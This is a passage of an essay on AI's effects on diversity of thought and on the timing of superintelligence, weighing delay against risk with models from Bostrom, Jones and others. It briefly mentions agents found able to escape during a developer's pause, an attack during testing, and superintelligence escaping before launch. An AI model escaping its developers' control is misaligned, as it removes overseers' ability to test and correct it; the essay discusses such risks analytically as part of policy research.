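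When Jiang and colleagues gave one model the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though both belonged to the Qwen family and so were hardly independent. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

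They also had 25 people judge each of several hundred answers. The automated judges that developers use in training matched people's average ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about. Training on such judges could therefore favour one taste where people's tastes differ.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are a poor comparison, since any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. They looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

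The reanalysis doesn't show that models are diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90.2% of the metaphors for time that they obtained from the original study. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

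Better prompts did help. With the strongest rewordings, such as telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

Experiments on people have given conflicting results about whether AI makes ideas more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers found more creative, but the stories were more alike. In a 2025 study by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, more than 800 participants saw ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before suggesting their own. Heavy exposure to AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied but not better.

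These were short tasks, so they can't show what happens to people who consult the same model every day for years. There is good evidence that models repeat themselves, but mixed evidence that they make people think alike. Even a modest effect would matter for a global brain, because adding more minds does little to correct an error they all share.

### Many worldviews and a few common rules

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) want technology to produce more kinds of mind and more ways of life. They imagine people, machines and mixtures of the two living by many worldviews. Each worldview would be open to exchange with its rivals and modular, so its holders could replace one part without giving up the rest. Temporary, voluntary coalitions, like the groups that form to write open-source software, would replace fixed hierarchies such as nation states.

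They argue mainly that a tightly connected world is fragile. A rumour can crash a market and a local disease can become a pandemic, and nobody can predict which small shock will spread. They think central control makes this worse. Like the accelerationists, they would rather people try many things at once, as evolution does, so that each failure does little harm and each success spreads.

This is a good reason to value disagreement, but it brings back the cell's problem. Veitas and Weinbaum write that each level of life is robust partly because of the "local fragility" of the parts below it. An extinction does almost no harm to life as a whole, even though every member of the species dies. A society that learned from failed experiments would need to protect the people in them.

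Veitas and Weinbaum rely on abundance for this because they expect that people will no longer have to compete to survive. But whether resources are abundant depends on how many minds share them. Even if technology could support a billion times as many minds as exist today, a community of digital minds that doubled every year would use up nearly all of that room about 30 years after it matched the present population. Everyone else could keep their ways of life only if somebody limited that community's growth.

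Some experiments could also destroy all the others. Veitas and Weinbaum themselves warn that one person with modest means could build a nuclear device or release a lethal germ. So a world of many views would probably need a few rules that everyone had to follow. In discussing lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. A permanent rule could require democratic decisions or ban certain weapons while leaving most other questions open.

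Central power has sometimes protected minorities. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black students could attend a school the governor had tried to keep them out of. But central power can also withdraw its protection. The French crown granted Protestants the right to worship in 1598 and revoked it in 1685, and perhaps 200,000 of them fled.

Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, in order to prevent that kind of reversal. AI could enforce such a rule far more strictly than any court, so the rule's exact wording would matter much more. A narrow rule that later generations could still reinterpret seems safer than a complete set of values.

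Countries might be able to live under common rules without a world ruler. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI systems to obey it. Each could then keep its own laws and beliefs without having to trust the other's leaders. But each would have to inspect the other's AI systems closely enough to be sure whom they obeyed, and researchers can't yet do that reliably even with their own models.

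## Whether delay costs more than it saves

Researchers might learn to check whom an AI system obeys if they had a few more years. But if a good superintelligence would cure most diseases, people it could have saved will die during the delay. Bostrom has weighed this tradeoff twice. In 2003 he concluded that safety matters vastly more than speed, and in 2026 that long delays are rarely worth it. His conclusions differ mainly because he first counted everyone who might ever live, and later only people already alive.

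### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which he put at 10¹³. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The civilisation could then support:

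10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time

If a life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost for each century of delay, which he rounds to 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also calculates the loss with ten billion biological humans around each star, which is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. A delay loses only the first part of the future, while a catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose that the future would last T years, that every year of it would be equally valuable, and that humanity has a probability S of reaching it. A delay of d years that raises S by one percentage point breaks even when:

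(S + 0.01)(T − d) = ST, and therefore d = 0.01T/(S + 0.01)

If T is a billion years and S is 80%, d is about 12 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" follows from his premises. Many writers have since treated the danger of failure as his main point. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that they often use the phrase to mean the cost of never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of expanding late.

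The calculation assumes that failing to create a happy person is a loss, even though nobody exists to miss the life. It also assumes that each life counts in full, no matter how many others there are or how far in the future it comes. Bostrom says his conclusion could still hold with some discounting of the future, but the figure of ten million years could not hold with much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, with S still at 80%, a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of only about 15 months.

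*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains that a steady risk of extinction acts mathematically like a discount rate. If civilisation still faced a 0.1% risk each year after building a good superintelligence, its expected future would be 1,000 years, and raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth about 12 years of delay. The argument for waiting millions of years therefore depends on civilisation becoming almost perfectly safe, as well as on galaxies lasting.

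Other dangers also make waiting riskier. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching a superintelligence against the background risks that people face until they have one. Suppose that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a combined 0.1% risk of extinction a year. The chance of survival is then highest if people wait about 29 years, by which time the launch risk is below 1%. That is a long delay, but far shorter than ten million years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

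### Counting only people alive now

The person-affecting view relevant here counts what happens to existing people and gives no weight to creating new people. Extinction is then bad because it would cut short about eight billion lives, and the 10³⁸ potential lives per century are not counted.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is a little over 0.7% of humanity. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would have saved all of them, and that launching it today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. If waiting a year reduces the risk to p, the wait pays when:

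0.993 × (1 − p) > 0.80, and therefore p < 19.4%

So a year's delay has to remove only about 0.6 percentage points of risk. The 20% is in the range of some prominent people's estimates. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023, and Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%. But neither was estimating the chance that everybody dies, and the gamble would be less terrible if a catastrophe left most people alive.

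The calculation also assumes that cures would reach everyone at once. If superintelligence saved only a third of the people who would have died that year, delay would be worthwhile with any risk below 19.8%. The calculation leaves out other dangers during the year, the quality of life before and after, and everyone not yet born.

It also treats humanity as one patient, although people of different ages face very different odds of dying. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year gains from waiting only if it lowers the risk below 15.8%. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07%, gains if it lowers the risk below 19.94%.

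### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the person-affecting case in much more detail. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers one with a patient whose heart disease will soon be fatal, and who must decide whether to have risky surgery. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once is then better than never launching if the risk of extinction, x, satisfies:

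(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore x < 97%

The answer depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, p₀ the risk of launching today, and r the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The best delay is:

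t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, it gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 2% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
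| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year. Waiting is often pointless when the risk falls very slowly, and a short wait is enough when it falls very fast. The longest waits come when the risk falls at a moderate rate or starts extremely high.

Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die in the first years of a delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 remaining years but implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than a third of that. The death rate among people now alive starts low and rises as they age. If it starts at just over 0.7% and rises linearly, with the same 40-year average, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about seven years instead of eight months. This considerably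 weakens his case for hurrying, though his reasons for not waiting forever still hold.

Other assumptions can also change the length of the delay. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay disappears. Aversion to risk lengthens the wait somewhat. Giving priority to the worst off shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

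Better medicine could matter more than any of these. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ordinary research would soon slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, since most people would still be alive. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. Narrow AI tools for biology could make it more likely, so spending heavily on them in the meantime is one way to reduce the harm of a delay.

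Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then perhaps pause before using it fully. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, as mostly favouring a rush. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he objects partly on behalf of people now alive. Bostrom wrote in the comments on his paper that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He had also planned to analyse the timing for future generations, but set that aside and said it might never get done.

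### Wealth against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as:

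risk per year × value of a year of life < growth per year

At the start, people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, so a 1% annual risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% annual growth the AI provides, so they should switch it on. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches ten. When that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth stops improving life, which Jones represents with γ.

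If γ is 1, wealth keeps adding to welfare without limit. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of extinction of about 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on, whether γ is 1 or 2.

The limit on what wealth can do is easy to see when γ is 2. Welfare at a consumption of c times today's level is then:

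7 − 1/c

In Jones's model, a life is worth 6 today and would be worth 7 with infinite wealth, so a person should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get that wealth. But the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, which makes the gain from AI smaller and lowers the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%.

The answer changes when AI also helps people live longer. In his second model, people either accept a one-time risk of extinction at the start or give up the AI permanently. The table shows the highest acceptable risk when AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year.

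| Value of γ | AI doesn't affect the death rate | AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumer goods do. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, so a 1% death rate brings the total discount to 2%. The present value of a person's remaining life is then 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises it to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% risk of extinction would cancel that gain exactly, which is why the last two figures in the right-hand column are just above 25%.

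In Jones's model, giving more weight to later generations makes people more cautious only if AI does not change the death rate. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, it then reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This second result is the opposite of what Bostrom found in 2003, mainly because people in Jones's model who refuse AI can never have it later. If they could wait ten years for a safer version, they would lose very little of a long future, and accepting a 91% risk would make no sense.

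Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and safety research. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added both, along with growth that doesn't depend on AI. He considered a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.9% or 0.95%, with AI raising growth to 30% a year. The pause helped only if extra wealth stayed valuable as people got richer, and if either people discounted the future lightly or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, the benefit was 3.27% of the value of the future. Houlden later found that an error in his separate calculation of the best length of pause had made him miss some worthwhile pauses.

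Spending, like delay, can reduce the risk from A.I. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger was justified in most of the cases he considered, even when he gave no weight to future generations. If spending could reduce the risk as fast as waiting does, people could be safer without waiting another year for cures. But some safety research can't be done until the systems it studies exist, and more money can't do much to speed that research up.

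### Whether waiting makes AI safer

All these calculations assume that the risk falls while people wait. Whether it does depends on when they wait and what they do with the time, which is why Amodei values an extra year more now than in 2023. Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety in the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test that system and use it to help with the work. In his fuller models, the best pause usually comes at that point and lasts from a few months to a few years.

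OpenAI's 11-day pause in September gives this some support, because it exposed several ways for agents to escape. But the Hugging Face attack is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice, because it happened during a test rather than after a launch. His model treats a system as harmless until its developers deploy it, but a superintelligence might escape, or thieves might steal it, while researchers were still working out whether it was safe. If that can happen, part of the delay has to come before anyone builds the system.

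A developer that pauses alone may simply let a less careful one finish first. Suppose that a year's pause would reduce a careful company's risk from 20% to 15%, and that its rival's system would carry a 30% risk. If the probability that the rival overtakes is q, the pause makes the world safer when:

0.15(1 − q) + 0.30q < 0.20, and therefore q < 1/3

A company with a two-year lead might meet that condition, but one with a three-month lead almost certainly wouldn't unless its rivals stopped too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls this a collective action problem, since no developer can prevent a catastrophe by stopping alone. This is a strong argument both against a long pause by one company and for a joint pause.

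Even a joint pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ended. If governments stopped large training runs for two years but research on efficiency continued, and the computing needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, developers would need only an eighth as much at the end. They could then skip several smaller steps, so people would have no experience with the systems in between. Governments could reduce the jump by gradually raising the limit on training runs or by also restricting research on efficiency.

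Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, push the work into secret military programmes, or lead governments to build a system of control that outlasts the danger. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. They are good reasons to design a delay carefully, but they don't show that delays usually make things worse.

### Keeping the choice open

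People who delay launching a superintelligence can still launch it later, but they might be unable to switch it off once they do. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying the adoption of a powerful technology can be best when some of its harms are hard to reverse.

The option's value depends largely on whether developers can fix a system that tests show to be unsafe. Suppose that a system has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being deadly, and that a year of tests would show which. With Bostrom's lifespans, launching now gives each person an expected 1,120 years (0.8 × 1,400). If developers test first, 0.7% of people will die before the launch. If a bad result meant that nobody ever launched, the expected total would again be about 1,120 years, so the tests would add almost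 nothing. If developers could use the result to build a safe system within another ten years, the total would rise to about 1,370.

Real tests would also be much less certain. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Repeated tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He still finds that the best policy is to launch or wait according to the results, rather than fix a date in advance. That policy would work only if the people in charge were willing to hold back a system that tests badly after spending billions of dollars on it.

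Waiting can close off options too, because a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each generation might prefer to leave the risk to the next. He defines an existential catastrophe to include any outcome that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, so endless stagnation would qualify even if everyone lived comfortably.

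If stagnation really were as bad as extinction, a small chance of it would matter a great deal. A delay that cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% would be worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent, s, satisfied:

(1 − s) × 0.85 > 0.80, and therefore s < 5.9%

Treating the permanent loss of superintelligence as equal to human extinction is hard to accept for anyone who values ordinary human life. A world without superintelligence could still have thousands of generations of people with families, music and slowly improving medicine. A permanent ban would also be hard to maintain as computing got cheaper. A ban would be more likely to become permanent if a single world authority enforced it with obedient AI systems. Governments could reduce that risk by writing an expiry date into any agreement, so that the ban ended unless they voted to renew it.

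*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a related argument, that people should work only on making superintelligence safe and leave every other problem for it to solve. Waiting makes sense when the problem is a slow search for new drugs that AI will soon do far faster, but much less sense when it is deciding who will control the system, because a bad decision could remove the chance to correct it.

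### What the disagreement is about

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could in principle find out how large the risk is, how quickly it falls, how soon cures would follow a launch, and whether rivals would respect a pause, though perhaps not in time. People who agreed on all of that would still disagree about whether it matters that future generations exist, whether a distant year counts for less than this one, and whether an 80-year-old's claim to more life is as strong as a child's.

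Some disagreements combine forecasts and values. People may discount the future because they think humanity might not survive to see it, which is a forecast, or because they care less about it, which is a value. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps public arguments about AI risk, describes the dispute over whether AI would protect humanity or succeed it as a conflict of both forecasts and evaluations. Jones points out that his own equations also contain an implicit value judgment, because they treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. He treats them as equal because each individual faces the same odds, but many people think the first is far worse, since nobody would be left to recover.

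The two kinds of dispute don't matter equally at every stage. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay at the start removes two percentage points. With an annual death rate of 0.7%, that is more than three times the drop that somebody who counts only living people would need in order to wait. Somebody who also counts future generations would wait too. They would begin to disagree only when the risk had fallen to about 6.6%, when the first would want to launch and the second would want to keep waiting. If the risk fell by only 2% a year, they would disagree from the start, because a year's delay would then remove just 0.4 percentage points.
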